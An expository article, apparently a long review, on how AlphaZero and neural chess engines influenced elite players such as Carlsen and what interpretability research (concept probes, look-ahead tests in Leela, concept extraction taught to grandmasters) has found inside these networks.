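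In the terms used for Go, Carlsen was applying an idea from AlphaZero rather than repeating its moves, though the opening was closely related. Unlike in AlphaZero's game, the queens were still on the board, he was a pawn down, and several pieces stood on different squares. Whether he applied the idea well depends on how good his position was, and Nielsen is not a neutral judge of that because he worked for Carlsen.

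Carlsen used the plan before AlphaZero. Sadler and Regan include a game he won against Vasily Ivanchuk in 2007, as a teenager, in which he played 15.h4, 16.h5 and 17.e5 against the Grünfeld. AlphaZero may have persuaded players that a plan they already knew worked more often than they had thought, even in positions where it looked too slow.

### Copying and applying in Carlsen's games

Nielsen discusses several other games from 2019 that he connects with AlphaZero. They vary in how much Carlsen had to work out for himself.

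| Opponent | Carlsen's choice | What AlphaZero had done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesley So | Sacrificed a pawn on move 10 | Played the same move in the same position | Draw |
| Maxim Matlakov | Sacrificed a pawn in the opening and built up slowly | Beaten Stockfish from nearly the same opening | Win |
| Shakhriyar Mamedyarov | Pushed the h-pawn to h6 | Used the plan in a different position | Draw |
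| Levon Aronian | Castled on the more open side | Tended to keep more free squares around its king | Draw |

Carlsen copied his move against So from AlphaZero, which had found it in a training game that DeepMind started from a position AlphaZero rated as unfavorable. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero chose the sacrifice only because its other options were worse. Carlsen's game ended in a draw, which was enough because he was Black in a tie-break where a draw wins the contest for Black.

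Against Aronian, Carlsen castled on a side that nobody had chosen in that position before. Sadler and Regan had counted the squares available to the king in AlphaZero's games and found that AlphaZero kept more of them free than traditional engines did. After Carlsen castled, his king had four free squares and Aronian's had two. Nielsen says it would be bold to call the move better than the usual one, only that it is playable and leads to a more complex fight.

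The Matlakov game is the clearest example of an idea remaining useful after the players leave the moves it came with. Matlakov departed from AlphaZero's game with a queen move on move 13, and Carlsen continued in the same spirit, giving up material and improving his position without hurry. According to Nielsen's analysis, Carlsen had the right plan on move 21 but chose the wrong move to carry it out. Matlakov, playing Black, then had an objectively fine position but was short of time, and he made a serious mistake on move 26. Carlsen missed the crushing reply, which he had intended to play and then forgot, and needed 80 moves to win.

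### What Carlsen said, and what others did

During the 2019 Norway Chess tournament, Carlsen said the influence of two "heroes" had made him "a very different player" in style (Doggers, 2019, *Carlsen Wins 2019 Norway Chess With Round To Spare*). One was AlphaZero, and the other was Daniil Dubov, a grandmaster who had helped him prepare for the 2018 championship match and often looked for early sacrifices. People often quote Carlsen as crediting AlphaZero alone.

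He also attributed his good results to ideas left over from the championship match and to his eagerness to recover his ranking after a poor run in 2017 and 2018. He felt his slow games in that tournament were not very convincing. His testimony is therefore good evidence that AlphaZero changed what he tried to do, but weak evidence that it made him stronger.

One player's account cannot show what other elite players did. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper about making AlphaZero's play more varied, states that AlphaZero influenced the style of professional players, citing *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), a study by Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta. Testing such a claim requires counts from before and after 2017. Players had long been advancing rook's pawns against castled kings, as Carlsen's 2007 game shows, so only a rise after AlphaZero's games were released would point to its influence.

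Many players might have learned to advance the h-pawn early from Carlsen rather than from AlphaZero. Stanford University's *Study reveals how cultural factors influence chess move choice* describes research on the openings of master games from 1971 to 2019. In one opening, players copied moves associated with wins more often than chance would predict, and in another they copied moves that top players had made in famous games. A world champion who keeps winning with an early h-pawn advance would spread it quickly, even among players who had never looked at AlphaZero's games.

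### 11.6 million moves by elite players

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for a change in the quality of play. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they collected the slow tournament games of the world's 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best players under 20 and the 20 best over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to grade the moves of both sides, more than 11.6 million in all. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which elite players usually know by heart, and everything after move 60.

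The main measure was accuracy, a score out of 100 for a player's moves in each game. The more those moves reduce the player's chance of winning, the lower the score. The other measures were how often players chose the engine's top move, how many centipawns they lost, and how often they made errors of different sizes.

Among the top 20, accuracy rose gradually over the whole period. The fitted curve is nearly flat until the mid-1990s, climbs until the early 2010s and then levels off. Players under 20 years old improved sharply around 1999, when home computers and the internet were spreading. Neural engines brought no distinct gain to either group. The oldest players improved from the mid-2010s, but their improvement began before the new engines existed, and the study had few of their moves from earlier years.

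The accuracy of the top 20 players correlated strongly with the rating of the best engine on sale (0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is limited evidence that engines influenced the players, because two things that both rise for 30 years will correlate even if neither affects the other.

Carlsen's own figures show the same pattern. His play was most accurate around 2012 and 2013. In 2018 and 2019, the years of his new style, it was among his best but did not reach that level. In those years he also began a run of 125 slow games without a loss. Carlsen's memory fits the graph quite well. In *Magnus Carlsen*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he had peaked twice, in 2013–14 and in 2019, with different strengths each time.

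An earlier analysis of 2.8 million moves, Bilalic and Vaci's *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, linked neural engines to a substantial improvement among top players. The introduction to the larger study still mentions such a gain, but its results show none, and the study concludes that the new engines have had no significant effect on the best players so far.

The data include only about four years of neural engines, and in the last two, 2020 and 2021, accuracy fell among both the top players and the juniors. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time limits or playing from home during the pandemic could explain the fall. They also note that Leela appeared at about that time, but it had been public since 2018. Because the fall affected half of the period, the study could easily have missed a small improvement.

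### What has happened since 2021

Stockfish added its neural network in the summer of 2020, so the study doesn't cover most of the time players have spent with it. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) covers later games. It describes how players sometimes doubted the older engines, especially in blocked positions where plans are slow. The neural version removed almost all of this doubt, and in their preparation players shifted from questioning the engine's choices to understanding them.

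The same paper reports that draws became more common in slow chess. The monthly rate fell and became erratic when the pandemic stopped most in-person play, then settled at a higher level and stayed there after tournaments resumed. Draws would be expected to rise if both sides made fewer losing mistakes, but also if players took fewer risks. Because the new engine was released in the middle of the pandemic, the paper does not treat its release as a test of cause and effect.

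According to TechSpot, the chess journalist Peter Doggers told Bloomberg that players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and now try to surprise their opponents with strange moves that the computer rates as equal. In the 2024 Candidates, the tournament that selects the world champion's challenger, Hikaru Nakamura chose a little-studied branch of a well-known opening even though it was considered weaker in opening theory.

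Nobody seems to have graded elite players' moves from 2022 onwards the way those from 1985 to 2021 were graded. Bilalić and colleagues have published their data and code, so extending the record by five years would mostly take computing time.

### How style can change while accuracy stays level

When several moves are equally good, a player can switch from one to another without changing the engine's grade at all.

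Nielsen gives an example from another game between Carlsen and Mamedyarov, two months before the one in Norway. Mamedyarov, playing Black, could have pushed his h-pawn deep into White's position, but he made a traditional move and the game was drawn. Stockfish at first rates the push poorly, then evaluates it as 0.00, the same as several other moves. Neither the live commentators nor the players at the press conference mentioned it. If grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero to consider such a move, an accuracy score cannot measure what they learned.

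A player may even accept a slightly worse move because it is harder to answer. Suppose White, in a level position, chooses a sharp move that loses ten centipawns. On the Lichess scale, this lowers White's winning percentage from 50% to 49.1%, which also lowers White's accuracy grade. If the opponent then loses 50 centipawns with the reply, White's winning percentage rises to 53.7%, higher than before the sharp move. The opponent's grade falls too, so if many players sought difficult positions, everyone's accuracy could fall even as players became better at creating problems for one another.

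Carlsen's win against Matlakov went roughly this way. But the argument can also be used to explain away too much. If choosing better positions were the full explanation, players who adopted AlphaZero's ideas early should have scored better against those who had not, at least until the others caught up. Carlsen's unbeaten run fits this prediction, but he was already the world's best player, and most of the games were draws.

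### What early chess computers taught

Access to a program can improve a chess player. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the first chess computers sold to the public, which reached Western Europe in 1977. Players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until 1989. The study compared the two regions from 1970 to 2000, using data on about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games.

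Western players gained about 11 Elo points relative to Soviet players. An 11-point lead raises a player's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. The two groups had developed similarly before 1977, the gap opened while only the West had chess computers, and it closed after 1989. Much else changed in Soviet chess around 1989, so the gap could have closed for other reasons.

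A comparison within each region is more convincing. Players benefited mainly if the best computer on sale was stronger than they were. In 1977 these players were amateurs, but by the 1990s they included grandmasters. The computers also helped most where there were few local tournaments, which suggests that they substituted for missing human opponents.

Chess computers were not perfect substitutes for human training partners. When an opponent blundered, players with access to computers were less likely than players without it to turn the mistake into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers rarely blunder the way tired humans do, so players who train against them get little practice at punishing such mistakes.

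### Why Go players gained more

Go professionals' opening moves improved markedly within three years of the first strong public engines. The simplest explanation for the difference from chess is that chess players had already learned from strong engines. On the rating list that Bilalić and colleagues use, the best commercial chess engine reached 2,872 in 2006, matching the highest yearly rating in their study for any human player. Go players had no such help before AlphaGo, when the best program was rated about 2,000 and the top professionals were near 4,000. Later programs passed 5,000 within a few years.

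If this explanation is right, chess players should have improved while engines were overtaking them, and they did. The top 20 became more accurate between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, and the sharp rise among juniors came early in that period. Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that players gained only from stronger machines also supports the explanation. But the share of the top 20's moves that matched the engine's choice rose by only about two percentage points from 1995 to 2010. An earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues, which covered only world champions and their opponents, found a rise of more than eight points. Databases and the internet arrived in the same years, so neither rise can be credited entirely to engines.

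It is less clear how much better the neural engines were for teaching players. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that neural engines were less than 30 Elo points stronger than the older ones, whereas Stockfish's developers estimated that it gained at least 400 from early 2016 to version 14. If the larger figure is closer, Stockfish was already far stronger than its users and improved greatly, but their play did not become measurably more accurate.

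The best chess players may also have had little room to improve, since some have averaged 97% accuracy over a year. But this can only partly explain why neural engines brought them no distinct gain. The juniors, who were rated about 200 points lower, should have had more room to improve, yet the engines brought them no distinct gain either. In Go, the strongest professionals reduced the losses from their opening moves almost as much as the weakest did.

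The excluded openings probably matter more. Go professionals improved mainly in the first 50 moves, where the engines' new joseki appeared, and the evidence for improvement in later moves is weak. Bilalić and colleagues excluded the equivalent part of each chess game, the first 10 moves. Carlsen's h-pawn advance against Mamedyarov began on move 13, within the graded moves, but the pawn sacrifice he copied against So came on move 10 and was too early to count. Elite players prepare well past move 10, so the grades should reflect some of their preparation. In a 40-move game, though, a one-point rise in accuracy from moves 11 to 20 would raise the average over the 30 graded moves by only a third of a point. Grading moves 1 to 20 separately would show whether chess and Go differ here or whether researchers have mostly looked at different stages of the two games.

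Improvement among opponents is a less convincing explanation. Elo measures players against one another, so it can hide a player's improvement when opponents improve too, but accuracy compares each move with the engine's choice. Better opponents could still lower accuracy by setting harder problems, though Go professionals also faced better opponents and their grades went up.

Draws may be a more important difference between chess and Go. In professional Go, White's compensation for moving second includes half a point, so one side nearly always wins, and a small loss of territory in a close game changes the odds. In chess, a player can make several slightly inferior moves and still draw. Once strong grandmasters reliably stay within that margin, an engine can do little to improve their moves. It can still show them which drawn positions a human opponent is most likely to lose.

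## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

Sadler and Regan worked out AlphaZero's habits by reading its games, so they had to infer why it pushed a rook's pawn or gave up a piece. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined the network itself. The team came mainly from DeepMind and Google and included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They wanted to know whether a network trained without human games had come to represent concepts that chess players have names for, such as king safety or a pinned pawn. If it had not, players would have little hope of understanding why it chose its moves.

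### How a concept probe works

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called its activity. The last layer feeds two outputs, the move probabilities and the estimate of the game's result. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without its tree search.

The researchers defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. A simple concept gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, including material, mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

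A probe is a simple model that tries to predict a concept's value from the activity of one layer. To fit one, the team drew about 100,000 positions from human games, computed the concept for each, and recorded the layer's activity a₁ to aₙ. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum:

prediction = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise (prediction − concept)² + λ × Σ|wᵢ| over the training positions. The second term penalises nonzero weights, so the probe sets most of them to zero and relies on a small part of the network's activity. For yes-or-no concepts, another function converts the probe's weighted sum into a probability. AlphaZero's network stays unchanged throughout.

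The team tested each probe on 30,000 positions outside its training data. For numerical concepts, the score is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect predictions 1. If the material balance typically differs from its average by two pawns, an r² of 0.75 means the probe is typically off by one pawn. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled the percentage of correct answers so that guessing scores 0 and 90% correct scores 0.8.

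A powerful enough probe could work out a concept from the position by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about AlphaZero. Using a weighted sum as the probe reduces this risk, because it can do very little calculation. The team also fitted the same kind of probe to the raw description of the board, to a network with random weights, and to random labels, which always gave a score of zero. Where a probe does better on the trained network than on the raw board and the random network, the improvement must come from what AlphaZero learned.

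### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues fitted new probes for every layer at many stages of the million-step training run. For many concepts, the probes' scores stayed low until about step 32,000, then rose quickly. From then on, scores increased with depth through the early layers and levelled off, typically by layer 10.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the concept, so the team also fitted a model that used a few of Stockfish's concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result.

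| Concept | When it begins to help predict AlphaZero's estimate | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Step 2,000 | Harder to read from late layers after step 100,000 |
| King safety, mobility | After step 8,000, strongly from 32,000 | A sharp rise at about step 32,000 |
| Threats | After step 8,000, strongly from 32,000 | A closer match to Stockfish's version at first, then a weaker one |
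| Imbalance (the value of particular combinations of pieces) | Step 32,000, then back to almost nothing | Readable in early layers but not in the last |
| Whether the opponent could give checkmate next move | Not included | Scores keep rising through the layers |
| Stockfish's total score | Not included | Best at layer 10, at the end of training |

When the model could use only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, its weights settled after about 128,000 steps near the values that beginners learn: about three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. These values describe AlphaZero's judgement fairly well on average, even though it became famous for giving up material.

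McGrath and colleagues looked at the test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish's formula did, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. The formula can ignore such exchanges because Stockfish's search follows them to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so the team thinks its network had to learn to allow for the recapture. In these positions, the probe misses Stockfish's score because the network's evaluation accounts for more than the formula does.

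### AlphaZero's openings and human history

White has 20 legal first moves. Before training, AlphaZero gave them all about the same probability, and by the end it had narrowed them down. Human players, by contrast, nearly always began with 1.e4 in recorded games from 1400 to 1800, moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, and later generations added alternatives.

McGrath and colleagues measured this spread by its entropy, −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is each move's share. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits to 2.86, equivalent to about seven equally popular moves. The human figure rose from 0.33 bits, equivalent to barely more than one move, to 1.87 bits, equivalent to nearly four, by the end of the twentieth century.

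The team points out that the comparison is not quite fair, because the human records come from relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner. Human beginners also try strange first moves, but few of their games reach a database. AlphaZero also trained on quick games with added randomness, which may have kept some inferior moves in its repertoire.

AlphaZero learned the basic openings in a short period between training steps 25,000 and 60,000. The combined probability it gave to the four most popular human replies to 1.e4 rose from 20%, the same as random choice, to 80%. Many human chess concepts became detectable in its network at about the same time. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed those concepts before it could recognise a good opening. The timing fits this explanation, but general improvement could have produced both changes.

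The team trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points, and the resulting networks differed on one of the most important positions in the Spanish Opening. Two of them gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and put more than 85% on the older move 3...a6. Many grandmasters consider the two defences equally good, though they thought the Berlin slightly worse until Kramnik championed it. So a program's strong preference may be an accident of its training run, and a player who copies it may drop a good alternative. AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin in its games against Stockfish could have been such an accident.

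Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of one training run. He gave his assessment before he saw the team's other results.

| Versions (training steps) | Result for the later version | What Kramnik thought it did better |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 against 16,000 | Won all 100 games | Judged material, especially in exchanges |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | Understood king safety and long-term sacrifices |
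| 128,000 against 64,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | Judged which attacks would succeed, and defended against the others |

The team generated 100 games for the last pairing, but the published results add up to 80. Kramnik saw less difference between the last two versions in quiet positional play and endgames.

His account matches the order in the statistics, with material first and king safety later. This is only one expert's reading of the games, and any strong player would look first for material and king safety. But the match is still informative because he could easily have described a different order.

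### Concepts nobody thought to test

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already written down as a rule. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is positive about the work but describes this limit as a concern for fuzzier subjects, where nobody can code the concepts reliably. Chess suits probing unusually well because engine programmers had spent decades turning players' ideas into formulas.

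Even a perfect probe would describe only a little of what the network is doing. It reads one weighted sum of the network's activity, and that activity can change in many ways without changing the sum. Most scores also stop rising by layer 10, halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers are either choosing the move or computing something not on their list of concepts. Any concepts that AlphaZero uses and people lack could well be among the unlisted ones.

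The team partly addressed this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which does not start from a list of chess concepts. It approximates the network's activity in each position as a sum of a limited number of recurring patterns, or factors, each with a weight of zero or more. A person then has to inspect each factor and decide what it represents. The team could interpret several, which is evidence that it did not find human concepts only because it looked for them. Most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

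Newer methods split a network's activity into many more pieces. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the first one's computation using features that people can inspect separately. The transcoder had 8,192 features, and the researchers annotated the first 20 from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the features are in arbitrary order. They report that the features are highly interpretable and cover many chess concepts. However, they analysed Maia-3, the latest in a series of networks that learn to predict human moves, and human concepts are less surprising there than in a network trained by self-play.

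This evidence doesn't show whether a network uses a concept when it picks a move. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) tests separately whether a concept is represented in the network and whether the network uses it. It studies a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The researchers used probes to look for the concept, then built positions that AlphaZero would win if it played the moves the concept required and lose otherwise. A failure shows that AlphaZero can't use the concept in that position, but a success could have another explanation. A more direct test is to change the network's activity and see whether its move changes.

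### Looking ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, ran such tests on a policy network from Leela Chess Zero. This network learned from searches by an earlier Leela network, and it reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess without doing any search itself. It has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the numbers for one square at a time.

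In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and then giving checkmate with a rook on h4. The network might choose the knight move because it resembles other good sacrifices, or because it has taken the rook move into account. To test this, the researchers altered the position slightly so that the best move changed. They then copied the network's activity at a single square from the altered position into the original one. If the network had been using the rook move, disturbing h4 should impair its choice of move more than disturbing most other squares.

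In 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, the network's choice of first move depended on where the player's second move would land. Disturbing the activity at that square in layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Disturbing the most influential of the unrelated squares would cut it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify the second move's destination from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

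Leela's policy network evidently does some calculating before any tree search. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult tactical puzzles, so their result shows little about quiet positions like the one before move 37. They also tested only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh counting both sides. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other.

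A network can also find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the final step of the same Leela network to the activity after each layer, to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68%. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead.

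Sandmann and colleagues used the same Stockfish 8 formulas as McGrath and colleagues to measure what each layer's preferred moves tended to achieve. In late layers, these moves tended to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the activity at layer 13 to give those threats less weight, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. This is better evidence than a probe can give that caution determined the network's move. It also means that a line of play found inside the network need not be the reason for the move it makes. The full engine usually recovers these solutions given time to search.

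### Human concepts in early and late layers

Human concepts may be easier to find in a network's early layers than near its output. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested for six human concepts in an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster strength. In layers 2 to 5, their better probes were usually 70–85% accurate at detecting whether a position illustrated a given concept. By layer 15, accuracy had fallen to 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%.

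This network, introduced in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), learned by predicting Stockfish 16's evaluations of moves in positions from 10 million online games, not by self-play. It is therefore weak evidence about what a program discovers from the rules alone.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the concepts depended on familiar positions. They collected 240 positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so memorised openings are useless. The table gives the results for their most accurate kind of probe, fitted to standard chess and then tested on both games.

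| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts (secure squares deep in enemy territory) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. Their summary gives the loss of accuracy as 10–20%, but the losses in the table range from about 4 to 11 percentage points, and accuracy stays well above guessing. The probes may also explain part of the loss. In standard games, a knight outpost tends to appear with a familiar arrangement of other pieces, and a probe fitted to those games may detect the arrangement as well. Probes fitted only to Chess960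 did no better overall, but they had just 40 examples of each concept. The team also reports no comparison with an untrained network.

The decline in the late layers may occur because the last layers have to choose a move, which doesn't require keeping the earlier information in a form that a simple probe can read. It doesn't have to mean that the network thinks in an "alien" way, as they put it. In Leela, Cruz's probes for future moves also improved through the layers and then got much worse at the last one. For most of AlphaZero's concepts, McGrath and colleagues found a plateau in the later layers, though material and imbalance did fade.

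The late layers still matter a great deal for understanding why a program chooses a move. When Sandmann and colleagues made Leela's network play from the activity at layer 10, its rating was 1,082. The complete network, only a few layers deeper, reached 2,268. This test probably understates what the earlier layers contribute, because it reads a move from an unfinished computation, but much of the final choice clearly forms in the late layers. Those are also the layers where McGrath and colleagues could explain the fewest factors in AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people did not already have.

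## New concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's late layers for unnamed ideas, which probes could not have found, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. They released a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023 and published the final paper in 2025. After studying AlphaZero's solutions to some puzzles, all four players found more of AlphaZero's moves in new puzzles. This is the most direct attempt so far to teach a superhuman program's ideas to top experts, but the study was very small and had no control group.

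### Positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree

The team started with positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept those where the networks of two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61% against the other. The stronger version must have learned its choice late in training, when AlphaZero was already far better than any human, so the idea behind it was less likely to be in a textbook.

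AlphaZero then ran its tree search on each position. The search yields one preferred line of play and many others that AlphaZero rated lower. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred line follows a plan motivated by one or more concepts. For example, the line might make White's pieces more active or avoid the loss of a piece. The team ignored any pair of preferred and rejected lines that had nearly the same value and about the same number of search passes, because AlphaZero's choice between them could have been arbitrary.

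Some rejected lines diverge from the preferred line at the first move, and others one or more moves later. Comparing the preferred line with all of them gives more information about what sets it apart.

### Finding the sparsest vector

A concept vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that is taken to stand for one concept. In practice it is a list of numbers, one for each number in the layer's activity. To find a vector v, the team solved this problem:

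minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every step t and every rejected line j

Here z⁺(t) is the layer's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is its activity at the same depth in rejected line j. The product v · z is the position's score for the concept, calculated by multiplying each number in the activity by the matching number in v and adding the results. The conditions require the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

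‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small sets most of those numbers to zero, as the penalty in the concept probes did. The aim is for v to contain only what is needed to tell the lines apart.

Taken literally, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every condition and has the smallest possible sum. A working version has to require a gap, for instance that the preferred line score at least 1 point higher.

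Suppose a layer had three numbers, and after the first move the preferred line's activity exceeded the rejected line's by (1, 0, −3). The vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that gives a gap of 1 between the lines' scores is (0, 0, −⅓), which uses only the third number. If the difference after the second move is (1, 0, 1), that vector fails because it gives the preferred line a lower score. The best vector that works for both moves is (1, 0, 0), which uses only the first number, the only one that is higher for the preferred line after both moves.

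Layer 19, the AlphaZero layer the team relied on most, has 16,384 numbers, almost certainly far more than the comparisons available from one position. Some vector will therefore nearly always fit those comparisons, whether or not AlphaZero has a concept there. Most of the evidence that a vector represents a concept has to come from what the team did with the vectors afterwards.

The researchers first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled, and it found vectors for them from a small number of examples. According to the preprint, amplifying one of these vectors inside the network shifted AlphaZero's moves towards the concept. This test did not cover the new concepts.

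### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero first

To test whether a vector fit more than one position, the team looked for other positions where it scored AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one at every step. These positions, which the team called prototypes, could each serve as a puzzle with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The first student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, the team chose the latest version whose top move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the test positions. This student could play chess but seldom found these moves. The team trained it to reproduce the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the others. For comparison, the team trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

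Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. In the published examples, 50 rounds of training on a small set of prototypes taught a student the concept as well as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. The student had not seen the test positions, so it could not have memorised the answers.

Training on the prototypes also improved the student's choices in random positions, more than training on random positions did. The prototypes were apparently good teaching material in general, so progress on a concept, whether by the student or by the grandmasters, does not necessarily mean that they learned only that concept.

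This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% requirement, so a candidate could fail because it was hard to teach or because weaker versions of AlphaZero already chose the moves.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The team also looked for concepts that people did not have. It fed 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the same network and compared the rank of the activity in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe the activity. Two numbers in a layer that always rose and fell together would add only one to the rank.

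| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the board) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had a rank about 5% higher than human games in layer 19, the last layer of the network's main part, and about 3% higher in layer 23, which belongs to the part that chooses moves. The team therefore looked for new concepts in those two layers. The higher rank does not seem to come from AlphaZero's games being longer and so having more varied positions, because their rank at the input was slightly lower than that of human games.

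The extra directions could contain ideas that people lack, but the rank only measures how many there are. It doesn't show that any of them is useful, or rule out directions found only in human games. The network had learned only from AlphaZero's games, so it may simply represent positions from such games in more detail.

For individual concepts, the team used a novelty score. It took the most important directions from each set of games and measured how well a combination of them could reproduce the concept vector:

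novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions the team used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, the two filters would leave about 17:

| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vectors | – | 1,000 |
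| After the teachability filter | 976 | 24 |
| After the novelty filter | 6 or 7 | 17 or 18 |

The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games have an advantage. The score also depends on what grandmasters have played, and a player may know an idea but rarely use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that an apparently new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for long-term pressure, and may be new only in the kind of position where it applies.

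### How the grandmasters did

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's Lichess review of the preprint. Schut and colleagues describe all four as former or current world champions, which is accurate only if titles in women's chess and fast chess count.

In phase 1, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuation. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random. It never told the players which puzzles shared a concept and gave no verbal explanations. According to the preprint, the players also wrote down their thinking, and the team counted a correct move as wrong if the reasoning behind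 it was wrong.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which would be correct if the phase 3 score were 7 of 16. Phase 3 had 15 puzzles, so the gain is 9 points.

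The four grandmasters studied 13 concepts in total, with different concepts for each player. Their scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

### The bishop move that provokes h6

One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves moving a bishop to a square in two steps instead of one. In a phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 (bishop to e3), a natural developing move. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, let Black attack the bishop with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The resulting position is the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

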